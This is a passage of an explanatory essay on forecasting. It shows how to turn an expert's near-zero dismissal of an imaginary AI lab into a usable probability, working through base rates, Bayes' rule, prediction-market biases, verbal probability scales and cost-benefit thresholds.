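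Greco defends reasoning with small models that leave out most possibilities, because nobody can keep track of them all. A poker player considers the 52 standard cards and ignores the chance that an opponent is holding a card from an invented suit. Since the probabilities in a model must add up to 100%, whatever the model leaves out has a probability of 0. Greco thinks that adding an entry for "something else" doesn't help much, because nobody can say how probable the evidence would be if something else were true. He concludes that, for people with limited minds, being open-minded means being ready to replace the model.

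Lindley would have accepted much of this. He allowed scientists to work with a simplified model and abandon it when the data were surprising enough, provided they gave it a probability near 1 but not exactly 1. That gives his scientist a rule for when to abandon the model. Someone who relies on replacing the model has to decide how much evidence is enough, then choose a new starting probability after seeing how things turned out. Many of Tetlock's experts misremembered their old forecasts as closer to the truth, so experts are unlikely to choose that probability fairly. Someone who wrote down 0.5% in advance can update it by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence.

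Greco's argument is also about possibilities that nobody has thought of. A critic who dismisses a named lab has already thought of its success and can easily give it a small probability. But the critic may not have imagined how the lab could succeed, as Rutherford hadn't imagined a chain reaction. A base rate partly covers this because it includes every past success, even those that came by routes critics had overlooked.

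### What the rule leaves open

Under Cromwell's rule, a forecaster may not say 0 but may say 1%, one in a million or one in a billion. If the event happens, the logarithmic score is 4.6 for 1% and 20.7 for one in a billion. The three independent observations that raise 1% to 91% raise one in a billion only to one in a million, and it takes nine of them to reach an even chance. A critic can therefore follow the rule and still ignore all the evidence a lab could plausibly produce, by choosing a small enough number. How small a number is justified depends on the record of similar forecasts and on the chance that the argument behind the dismissal is wrong.

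## Turning someone else's near-zero into a usable probability

Suppose a software firm is planning its next six years and wants to know whether to take Tern, a young AI lab, seriously. Tern and its figures are imaginary. It has 60 researchers, $400 million, founders who used to work at a leading lab, and one released model that ranks about thirtieth. An expert tells the firm that Tern has "no chance" of building one of the five best models within three years and, when pressed, puts the chance at 0.1%. The firm can work out its own probability in five steps.

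### Step 1: Take a base rate

The firm should choose a reference class before it considers the expert's remark. Tern belongs with well-funded labs that had experienced founders but no leading model yet. If the firm finds 40 such labs from earlier years, and two of them reached the top five within three years, the base rate is 5%.

A wider reference class can make almost anything look hopeless. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues asked forecasters in 1988 and again in 1997 which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons. Each time, they asked about 21 countries that had a weapons programme, had once had one, or could plausibly build one. Over 25 years, five of the 42 cases came true, a base rate of 12%. If they had asked about all 200 or so countries both times, the rate would have been just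 over 1%, because the list would have been full of countries like Iceland and Fiji that were not plausible candidates. Counting every startup with "AI" in its name lowers Tern's base rate in the same way.

The firm also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. If it narrows the class to labs without their own data centres, the base rate already accounts for that fact, so an expert who dismisses Tern for having no data centre adds almost no new information.

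### Step 2: Treat the dismissal as evidence

How far a dismissal should lower the estimate depends on how often the expert dismisses ventures that go on to succeed and how often the expert dismisses those that fail. If b is the base rate, Bayes' rule gives:

chance of success after a dismissal = (share of successes dismissed × b) ÷ (share of successes dismissed × b + share of failures dismissed × (1 − b))

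Suppose experts dismiss half of eventual successes and 95% of failures. If they dismiss Tern, which has a base rate of 5%, its probability of success is 0.5 × 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95), or 2.7%. The same verdict of "no chance" would imply a probability of 0.5% for a venture with a base rate of 1%, and 12% for one with a base rate of 20%.

The result also depends on the expert:

| Successes dismissed | Failures dismissed | Base rate 1% | Base rate 5% (Tern) | Base rate 20% |
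|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 80% | 95% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 17% |
| 50% | 95% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 12% |
| 10% | 60% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

An expert who dismisses successes and failures at the same rate, as in the top row, provides no information. For a dismissal to lower Tern's probability of success to 0.1%, an expert who dismisses 95% of failures would have to dismiss fewer than 2% of successes. Hardly any expert can have shown that much skill.

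Analysts' grades for Canadian inventions provide real rates to compare with these. If grades D and E count as dismissals, in 1989–93 the analysts dismissed 25% of the ideas that reached the market and 79% of those that didn't. In 1994–2001 they dismissed 65% and 85%. For Tern, the earlier rates give 1.6% and the later ones 3.9%, so 2.7% is a reasonable middle figure. The comparison is imperfect, though, because inventions are not AI labs and these analysts spent hours on each idea.

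An expert who dismisses nearly every venture is more informative when they make an exception. At the 50% and 95% dismissal rates, the expert spares half of the successes but only 5% of the failures. If this expert had not dismissed Tern, its chance of success would have risen from 5% to 34%.

### Step 3: Allow for a faulty argument

Step 2 uses only the expert's verdict. If the expert also gives an argument that the firm can examine, the firm should use this step instead of step 2, because using both would count the same dismissal twice.

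The expert's argument is that the leading labs spend billions of dollars a year on computing and Tern has $400 million. The 0.1% is the chance of success if that argument is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't:

chance of success = (chance if the argument is sound × probability that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × probability that it is flawed)

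If the expert's argument is 95% likely to be sound, and Tern would have a 5% chance of success if it isn't, Tern's overall chance is 0.1% × 95% + 5% × 5%, or about 0.35%. That is more than three times the expert's 0.1%, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

If the argument for failure is flawed, the chance of success is the 5% base rate. A flawed argument for failure isn't evidence of success, so the firm returns to the estimate it had before hearing the argument.

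Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Their test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for such a disaster, but even with good physics, nobody can be that sure an argument is sound.

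The correction matters only when the stated probability is very low. If the expert had given Tern 3% instead of 0.1%, the same formula would have raised it only to 3.1%.

#### How likely is the argument to be sound?

Ord and colleagues suggest checking an argument's theory, its model and its calculations separately. For Tern, the theory is that spending on computing largely decides how good an AI model is. The model is that Tern's spending will stay near what $400 million can buy. The calculation compares the two budgets. Suppose the firm gives the theory 95%, the model 80% if the theory holds, and the calculation 99%. Multiplying these gives about a 75% chance that the argument is sound.

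The model gets the lowest figure because it depends on what investors will do, and the similar argument that Musk and Karpathy made about OpenAI in 2018 was wrong about that. The calculation can't get 100% either. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. They also cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a minimum for serious flaws, because journals don't retract every flawed paper. An expert's remark in a meeting gets much less checking than a paper.

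If the argument has a 75% chance of being sound, Tern's chance is 0.1% × 75% + 5% × 25%, or 1.3%. The 2.7% from step 2 corresponds to only a 47% chance that the argument is sound, so the firm trusts the expert somewhat more after reading the argument.

#### The objection that these are guesses

The 75% is a guess, and the 5% rests on two successes among 40 labs, so the firm has replaced an expert's number with two uncertain ones of its own. The expert's 0.1% also rests on a guess, that the argument is certain to be sound. The table gives the result for other guesses.

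| Probability that the argument is sound | Chance if flawed: 1% | Chance if flawed: 5% | Chance if flawed: 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| 95% | 0.15% | 0.35% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 0.33% | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 2.6% | 10% |

Every entry is above 0.1%. Responding to the objection that doubt about an argument could lower the probability as well as raise it, Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general, but note that when the argument's figure is extremely low, almost any other figure is higher.

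The objection is stronger against the size of the correction. A listener who likes Tern could choose 50% and 20% and get 10%, a hundred times the expert's figure. The firm can limit this by using the base rate from step 1 as the chance if the argument is flawed, and by judging the argument from how often similar ones have proved sound. The firm should also keep the range, since the table doesn't show whether 0.35% or 1.3% is nearer the truth.

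### Step 4: Match the deadline

The expert spoke about three years and the firm is planning for six. If the yearly chance of an event stays the same, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is:

1 − (1 − yearly chance)^T

A 0.5% yearly chance compounds to about 4.9% over ten years, and a 1% yearly chance to 9.6%. A critic who says every January that a lab has almost no chance this year could be right each time, but anyone who took that as a forecast for the decade would badly underestimate the lab's chances.

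People are poor at converting a yearly probability into one for a longer period. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. Some people add up the years and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. In the study, most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised their estimates too little for 10 and 25 years. The experts on nuclear proliferation came closest to the compounded figures. The forecasters may have believed that the yearly risk would fall, which would excuse some of the gap, but Tetlock and colleagues doubt that it fell in that period.

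The study also shows how rounding can hide a risk that builds up. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. A 4% chance in every five-year period rounds to zero over five years but grows to 18% over 25 years.

For Tern, the formula converts 1.3% over three years into 2.6% over six. That is probably too high, because a lab that hasn't reached the top five after three years may have run out of money. If half of such labs survive and have the same chance in the next three years, the total is about 2.0%. Survivors may have raised more money, which would weaken the expert's argument, so the firm might use 2% as a rough estimate.

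### Step 5: Compare independent sources

Suppose five more experts dismiss Tern. If all six judged independently at the rates in step 2, their dismissals would lower the probability from the 5% base rate to 0.11%. If the other five are only repeating the original expert, the probability stays at 2.7%. So the firm has to ask each expert for a reason and group the dismissals by reason.

Suppose five of the six talk about computing budgets. Together they count as roughly one dismissal, which step 3 has already used. The sixth tested Tern's model against its rivals on real work and found it poor. This is separate evidence, so at the rates in step 2 it lowers the firm's probability from 2.0% to about 1%.

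Experts who repeat a known argument add a little evidence, because they could have disagreed. If an expert who has heard the budget argument accepts it for 90% of future successes and 97% of future failures, their dismissal would lower a 2.7% probability of success only to 2.5%.

According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), eight panelists forecast which company would lead a coding test at the end of 2026, and seven of them said the factor most likely to change the outcome was that OpenAI had not yet released a coding version of GPT-5.6. Their forecasts are useful, but they overlap too much to treat as eight separate opinions.

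A second argument is most useful if it could be right even when the first is wrong. Ord and colleagues make this point about catastrophes, and it applies to Tern too. If the sixth expert had offered an unrelated argument, also 75% likely to be sound, the chance that both were flawed would be 25% × 25%, or about 6%. The three-year estimate would fall from 1.3% to 0.4%, whereas two versions of the budget argument would leave it at 1.3%.

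As with sharpening, the best way to combine experts' forecasts depends on how much their information differs. Tetlock and colleagues compared a simple average with a method that starts from the base rate and estimates how much separate information each forecaster has. The second method did better over 5 and 10 years, and the simple average did slightly better over 25. One explanation they offer is that specialised knowledge still helps over 10 years, while over 25 years the differences between forecasters are mostly random error. This is a reason to be more cautious about counting several dismissals as separate evidence when they concern the distant future.

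Tern's estimate has now gone from the expert's 0.1% to about 1%. It would be very different with another base rate:

| Stage | Base rate 1% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for a faulty argument | 0.33% | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| Six years instead of three | 0.49% | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| After the sixth expert's test | 0.26% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The expert's words and the arithmetic are the same in every column, but the last figure in the bottom row is about 16 times the first. If the firm has only one more afternoon for the question, it should probably work on the reference class.

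### Market prices near zero

Prediction markets can provide an independent probability estimate, but their prices are much less reliable close to zero. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 2 cents can be read as a 2% chance. Over most of the range, this reading works fairly well. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied more than 300,000 prices on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and found that events with higher prices happened more often.

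One reason is the favourite–longshot bias, the tendency of bettors to pay too much for unlikely outcomes. On Kalshi, people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. If those contracts cost 5 cents on average, a 60% loss before fees would mean that the events happened about 2% of the time.

Fees take a larger share of small bets. In the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer 7% of P × (1 − P), where P is the price in dollars, and rounded the total up to the next cent. Someone who bought a single contract at 2 cents paid a 1-cent fee, which added 50% to the cost. On 1,000 contracts, the fee was $1.38 on top of $20. Kalshi also has no price below 1 cent, so a price of 1% can stand for a chance of 1% or one in a million.

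The bias is harder to pin down on Polymarket, a larger market. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used 588 million trades and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar, though the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8. The loss was 6 cents when each question counted equally. When each event (a group of related questions) counted equally, there was a gain of 4 cents, because events with many questions tended to do worse. In the technology category, where questions about AI labs probably belong, the loss was about 20 cents per dollar. At that rate, a 2-cent contract is worth 1.6 cents, a difference that matters to a trader but hardly at all to a firm choosing between 0.1% and 2%.

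A price can also stay too high because betting ties up money until the deadline. To bet against an event priced at 3.8 cents, a trader pays 96.2 cents and gets back $1 if it doesn't happen, a gain of about 4%. If the deadline is a year away and a bank pays 4%, the trader has no reason to make the bet, even if the event is impossible. Bürgi and colleagues describe research by Page and Clemen on the InTrade market, which found that long shots were too expensive well before the deadline but not close to it.

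Tied-up money can't fully explain the error, though. The Kalshi losses were on contracts within ten days of closing, when interest is negligible. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found that losses on Polymarket were no smaller in events where traders needed less cash to bet against an outcome. The error can also change direction. Qiu and Qiu (2026) found in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* that long shots were overpriced mainly far from the deadline, while favourites were overpriced by much more in the last 12 hours. If the favourite is too expensive, the other outcomes combined are probably too cheap. So no fixed correction will turn a market price near zero into a probability.

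#### Markets on the best AI model

Several markets let people bet on which company will have the best AI model on a given date, and the lowest prices often reflect very little trading. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December 2026?* tracked Polymarket's prices in late July 2026. DeepSeek stood at 2 cents and a placeholder called "Company B" at 50 cents, although nobody had traded either contract. A copy of the Polymarket page, *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, shows Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, DeepSeek and ByteDance at 1% each, with only $625 to $805 of trading on each company, so a single trader could have set any of those prices.

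Prediction-market prices can become more accurate as trading grows. The data site Dune followed Polymarket bets on when Anthropic would list its shares, and found that the price became more accurate as trading grew from $12,000 to $197,000 in three weeks. But heavy trading on a long shot doesn't mean it has a real chance. In the market for November 2025, which Google won, Accrue shows $2.7 million of trading on Mistral, a French lab, against $833,000 on Google. Some of the Mistral traders were presumably betting against it for a tiny but almost certain gain.

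The displayed percentage also leaves out the range of chances that fit the market's prices. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* displayed a 2% chance of a value below $1.25 trillion. Buying "Yes" cost 2.4 cents and buying "No" cost 99.4 cents, so the prices were compatible with any chance between 0.6% and 2.4%.

A market's rules also matter. Accrue explains that a ranking based on the Chatbot Arena site decided the February 2026 market, and that a tie went to the company whose name came first in the alphabet. This put xAI at a slight disadvantage. Kalshi's market on the best coding model had nine contracts, all of which would pay nothing if an unlisted company won, and the panel of eight put the chance of that at 9.5%. Unlisted companies had no price, but that doesn't mean the market gave them no chance.

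In mid-October 2026, 商傳媒 reported that Polymarket gave OpenAI less than a 1% chance of having the best model at the end of the month and Google a 70% chance. The price covered only first place on one ranking less than three weeks later, so it didn't measure OpenAI's prospects as a company.

Suppose a market prices Tern at 1 cent to have the best model at the end of this year, on $700 of trading. The firm is asking about the top five over six years, so it should ignore the price and keep its own estimate of 1%. A low price deserves weight if the market covers the same outcome, has drawn a lot of money and has only a small gap between its buy and sell prices.

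### Multiplying many guesses

People often arrive at a tiny probability by listing everything that has to go right and multiplying the probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this for AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. It breaks the outcome into steps in software, hardware and politics, gives each a probability between 16% and 95%, and gets 0.4%.

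Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders framed theirs that way. But small errors build up. Ten steps at 58% each give about 0.4%, while ten at 68% give 2.1% and ten at 78% give 8.3%. Few people could justify choosing 58% over 68% for a step that nobody has ever taken.

It is also hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have succeeded when estimating a later one. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of six stages that the statistician Nate Silver said Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. At 50% each, his chance of passing all six was less than 2%. By the same figures, he would still have had only a 25% chance of winning after passing four stages. Arbital argues that the low starting forecast may have been reasonable but the 25% was not, because a candidate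 who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described the fallacy, listing this failure to update first among its causes.

Suppose a critic of Tern lists six steps. It must raise $2 billion (20%), buy enough chips (50%), hire enough researchers (50%), avoid a failed training run (50%), find enough data (50%) and release the model before its rivals move on (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.75%. But a lab that has raised $2 billion can buy chips and hire people fairly easily. If the probabilities for those two steps rise to 90%, and those for the last three rise to 60%, 70% and 80%, the product is 5.4%, close to the base rate from step 1. This estimate still leaves out any route that skips a step, such as a cheaper training method that makes the $2 billion unnecessary.

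Listing many routes to success can instead make the estimate too high. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each would give Tern a 65% chance of success, but such routes are rarely independent, and most of the 10% figures would be too high.

Step 3 also multiplied three guesses to get the 75% chance that the expert's argument is sound. But if the guesses in step 3 are too low, they move the answer towards the base rate, whereas in a long chain they would move it towards zero.

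### Raising every dismissal to 15%

The opposite shortcut is to raise every near-zero forecast to 15%, the share of such forecasts that Tetlock found to be wrong. An expert's dismissal would then triple Tern's estimated chance, from 5% to 15%.

At the rates in step 2, a dismissed company has a 15% chance only if the base rate was about 25%, which is far too high for a young lab trying to overtake nearly everyone else. A fixed 15% also ignores whatever skill the experts have. It gives the same probability to a dismissed company that should be at 0.5% and one that should be at 12%, so the firm can't tell which to watch.

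## Stating a near-zero forecast and acting on it

The firm needed five steps to get a usable probability for Tern because the expert had given only the words "no chance" and a bare 0.1%. An expert who states the forecast in full saves listeners most of that work, but they still have to decide whether the probability is high enough to act on.

### Writing the forecast out

An expert should state the outcome, deadline, condition and number, along with the main reason for the forecast and the evidence that would multiply the odds. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets a similar standard. Under its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, analysts should give the likelihood, timing and nature of an event, state any assumption that the argument depends on, and name signs that would change their minds.

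The table shows two dismissals rewritten in this form. One is the expert's remark about Tern, and the other comes from an imaginary critic who shares LeCun's view of language models. All the numbers are invented.

| | A lab | A technical approach |
|---|---|---|
| Original remark | "Tern has no chance" | "Language models are a dead end" |
| Outcome | Tern has one of the five best models in the Artificial Analysis ranking | A system built around a language model meets the LEAP panel's definition of artificial general intelligence |
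| Deadline | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2035 |
| Condition | Tern raises less than $2 billion | None, and developers may add images and video |
| Probability | 0.3%, or 1% without the condition | 5% |
| Main reason | The leading labs spend billions a year on computing | Text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world |
| Evidence that would multiply the odds | A top-ten score on a test with unpublished questions (by 10) | One model learns several unfamiliar office jobs from their manuals (by 5) |

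Different listeners need different probabilities for Tern. Suppose the expert gives it a 20% chance of raising $2 billion, a 4% chance of success if it does, and a 0.3% chance if it doesn't. Its overall chance of success is then 20% × 4% + 80% × 0.3%, or about 1%. The software firm needs that overall figure, while an investor who might provide the $2 billion needs the 4%.

Writing out the dismissal of language models reveals a gap in the argument. The critic's reason is about the physical world, but the panel's definition covers only non-physical work. The critic can change the outcome to something physical, such as learning to drive, or keep it and accept that the reason hardly supports a forecast below 1%. Here the critic has settled on 5%, which is no longer near zero, and many AI researchers would put the probability far higher.

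The multipliers also apply when a lab misses a milestone. Suppose half of the labs that will become contenders get a top-ten score by mid-2028, compared with 5% of the others. If Tern hasn't got one by then, the expert should multiply its odds of becoming a contender by 0.50 ÷ 0.95, which roughly halves them.

### How people read "remote"

Many experts would rather write "remote" than 0.3%. Several official bodies have published scales that assign numbers to such words, but the scales differ at the lowest probabilities. The figures for the British scale come from Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*.

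| Scale | Lowest term | Meaning | Next term |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies (ICD 203) | "Almost no chance" or "remote" | 1–5% | "Very unlikely", 5–20% |
| UK Defence Intelligence | "Remote" or "highly unlikely" | Under 10% | "Improbable" or "unlikely", 15–20% |
| The UN's climate panel (IPCC) | "Exceptionally unlikely" | Under 1% | "Very unlikely", under 10% |

Only the climate panel has a term reserved for probabilities below 1%. A US analyst who thinks an event has a 0.3% chance must choose a term for a probability at least three times as high. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, points out that the American and British agencies didn't base their scales on evidence about how analysts use words. An earlier study asked 119 CIA analysts which phrases they would choose, and they gave 170 different ones.

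Readers don't follow the scales closely either. Ho and colleagues asked intelligence analysts to rate how well each percentage, in steps of ten, matched each phrase. The best match for "remote chance" averaged 23% among about 30 Canadian analysts and 17% among about 25 British ones. The Canadians' average for "remote chance" was slightly higher than their average for "very unlikely". These averages probably overstate the typical reading, because the answers varied so much that a few very high ones must have pulled them up. Still, some professionals evidently read "remote" as a probability many times higher than the official one.

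Readers interpret a probability phrase much more accurately when the number is printed beside it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. With words alone, the answers overlapped the official range by 32% on average. A link to the official table raised the overlap only to 39%, partly because fewer than half of the people clicked on it. Printing the range in brackets after the phrase raised it to 66%. The sentences didn't include "almost no chance", but people asked about that phrase separately gave it a higher probability than the official 1–5%.

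Stating a near-zero forecast as a number also has problems. In an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants, Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, found that over half of the percentages people gave for common phrases were multiples of ten, and almost a third ended in a five. Someone who rounds to the nearest five can't give a figure between 0% and 5%. Writing "1 in 300" avoids this, but asking for odds instead of a percentage can change the answer. In a discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said that the organisers of the 2022 tournament had been surprised by how much the public's answers to a survey depended on whether it asked for odds or probabilities. It is safer to give both, as in "0.3%, or about 1 in 300".

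The wording of a forecast can also affect what people decide to do. Teigen (2025) asked people to complete a sentence about how much it was possible to win in a lottery, and 80% wrote $1,000. When the sentence said "almost impossible", they wrote $1,000 again. Both phrases fit the same prize, but "possible" draws attention to winning and "almost impossible" to losing. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effect was "quite uncertain", although other people gave the two phrases the same probability. "Tern has a small chance" and "Tern has almost no chance" can both mean 1%, but an investor might react to them differently.

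#### Fermi's "remote possibility"

The best-known argument about the word "remote" took place at Columbia University early in 1939. The account comes from Szilard (1968), *Reminiscences*, an edited transcript of tapes made around 1960. Chemists had just split uranium. Leo Szilard thought the process might release neutrons, allowing a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb, and he wanted physicists to keep quiet about it. He asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to tell Enrico Fermi, who responded "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked for a number, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

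The quotation is accurate, but it rests on one participant's memory of a conversation about twenty years earlier. Some retellings also change what happened next. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, Fermi reconsiders and loses an argument about whether to publish. In Szilard's account, Fermi had already raised the possibility of a chain reaction himself at a private meeting, and he went on playing it down. He agreed to delay publication but changed his mind when a French group published first. The department head then sided with him, and the Columbia papers appeared that April.

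Fermi's 10% may have been a reasonable estimate, since one success can't refute it, but calling it "remote" was misleading. On the ICD 203 scale, 10% is "very unlikely", while "remote" means 1% to 5%. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, and Szilard thought it meant taking precautions as if it would happen. Knowing the number didn't settle their disagreement, which was about what to do at 10%.

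### What rounding costs

Supporters of vague words often argue that people can't judge political events precisely enough to justify numbers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions for the Good Judgment Project. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the category it fell in, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

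| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as in ICD 203 | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% worse | 40% worse |
| Three ("low", "medium" and "high" confidence) | 12% worse | 236% worse |

These averages include a few questions with very large losses. On the median question, the equal categories made superforecasters' scores 10% worse and the ICD 203 categories made them 1.7% worse.

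Most of the loss from rounding occurs near 0 and 100%. The lowest of the seven equal categories runs from 0 to 14%, so a forecast of 1% becomes 7%. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score rises from 0.0001 to 0.0049, which is 49 times as high. The lowest ICD 203 category is much narrower, so 1% becomes about 3%. Superforecasters' scores were already so good that a small absolute loss is large as a percentage, so the 40% figure doesn't mean that 40% of the useful information was lost.

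Rounding forecasts near zero sometimes helped ordinary forecasters. Changing every forecast of 0 to 14% to 7% made superforecasters' Brier scores on those forecasts 86% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, it made Brier scores 3.4% worse on average but slightly better on the median question, and it improved logarithmic scores on the median question by 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters had gone closer to zero than they should have, and rounding partly corrected this.

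The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, which covers an earlier version of the study, quotes Friedman as saying that forecasters gained most from precision when they described very small probabilities, and that the difference between 5% and 2% can matter a great deal for policy. In the final version, that gain is clear only for the superforecasters, so precision near zero is valuable when it comes from people who have shown they can be that precise.

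The study can't show whether even superforecasters can tell 0.1% from 0.01%. Friedman and colleagues counted 0% as 1% when they calculated logarithmic scores, and the Brier score hardly distinguishes between such small numbers. The average forecast also came only 76 days before its question closed. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, by the organisers of the 2022 tournament on existential risks, lists better ways of obtaining low-probability forecasts among the problems they still had to solve.

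### Choosing a floor

A floor is the lowest probability that a forecaster is entitled to state. A long record of similar cases can support a low floor, though by the rule of three it takes about 300 failures without a success to reach 1%. An argument that the venture will fail can support a lower floor, but not one below the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance that the venture succeeds if it is.

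With Tern's 5% base rate, the floor is 0.25% if the expert is 95% sure of the argument about computing budgets, and 1.25% if the expert is 75% sure. To justify a forecast of 0.01%, the expert would have to be 99.8% sure of that argument, which is about what investors and engineers will do over the next three years.

A forecast of 0.01% implies that about one in 10,000 labs dismissed in this way would succeed, and there have never been 10,000 such labs. An expert who says "under 1%" claims only what they can support. The gap between the two forecasts grows when favorable evidence arrives. If the true chance is 0.5% and Tern produces evidence that multiplies its odds by 100, the probability rises to 33%, but a listener who started from 0.01% would reach only 1%.

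A forecast of "under 1%" can't be scored, and it doesn't help a firm whose decision depends on whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.9%. The expert can solve both problems by adding a best guess, as in "under 1%, and use 0.5% if you need one number".

Some forecasts should be much lower. A 0.3% chance over three years, spread evenly, is about 0.002% in any one week, so an expert can safely say that Tern will almost certainly not reach the top five by next Friday. A very narrow outcome, or a count of many thousands of similar cases, can also justify a forecast that small.

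### When a small probability is worth acting on

Suppose that a precaution costs C and would avoid a loss of L. Someone who takes it pays C whatever happens, while someone who doesn't has an expected loss of p × L, where p is the probability of the event. The precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or:

p > C ÷ L

Suppose the software firm could pay $200,000 a year to track a lab closely, and the early warning would save it $50 million if the lab broke through that year. Tracking is worth the money if the chance of a breakthrough that year is above $200,000 ÷ $50 million, or 0.4%. Chances of 1% and 0.1% a year both sound like "no chance" in conversation, but only the first is above that threshold. Tracking avoids an expected loss of $500,000 a year at 1% but only $50,000 at 0.1%, which is $150,000 less than it costs.

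The cost and the probability have to cover the same period. The firm's estimate for Tern was 1% over six years, which is about 0.17% a year, so close tracking isn't worth the cost. The calculation also assumes that the warning would save the whole $50 million. If it would save only half, the threshold doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%.

Cheaper precautions have lower thresholds. Asking an employee to check Tern's results twice a year might cost $5,000. Even if that saved only $10 million, the threshold would be 0.05%, and Tern passes it.

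If the firm finds 0.1% and 1% equally likely to be right, it should use their ordinary average, 0.55%, and pay for the tracking. The expected loss depends on the average probability, so using the midpoint on a scale of odds, about 0.3%, would give the wrong answer. Using 0.1% to be safe would also be a mistake, because the higher estimate is the more cautious one.

Szilard's decision was easy by this standard. He borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium. With a 10% chance of a positive result, the experiment was worth doing if the knowledge was worth more than $20,000. He and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in one afternoon.

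### Planning for forty labs

If 40 labs like Tern each have a 1% chance of reaching the top five within six years, and their outcomes are independent, the probability that none succeeds is 0.99^40, or 67%. That leaves a 33% chance that at least one does. The firm can therefore be confident that any particular lab will fail, but much less confident that all of them will.

The labs aren't really independent, because a cheap new training method could help many of them at once and a fall in investment could ruin many. In each row of the table, every lab still has a 1% chance.

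| How the labs' chances are linked | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Only one of them can succeed | 40% |
| Independent | 33% |
| A 10% chance of a shared boost that gives each lab 5.5%, otherwise 0.5% each | 25% |
| A 2% chance of a shared boost that gives each lab 40%, otherwise 0.2% each | 10% |
| All succeed or all fail | 1% |

The average number of successes is 0.4 in every row. When the labs' fortunes are closely linked, it is less likely that any lab succeeds, but more likely that several succeed at once. How this affects the firm's expected loss depends on whether each new rival adds to the harm. If each one would cost the firm another $50 million, the expected loss is 0.4 × $50 million, or $20 million, however the labs are linked. If the first rival would cost the firm $50 million and later ones nothing more, the expected loss is $16.5 million for independent labs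 and $500,000 for labs that all succeed or fail together.

One person could watch the whole group for perhaps $500,000 a year, or $3 million over six years. Against a single $50 million loss, that spending breaks even at a probability of 6%. The group's probability is above 6% in every row except the last, although no lab justifies close tracking alone. Watching the group also protects the firm against a mistake about any one lab, since the firm doesn't need to know which one will succeed.

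### Agreements, grants and second looks

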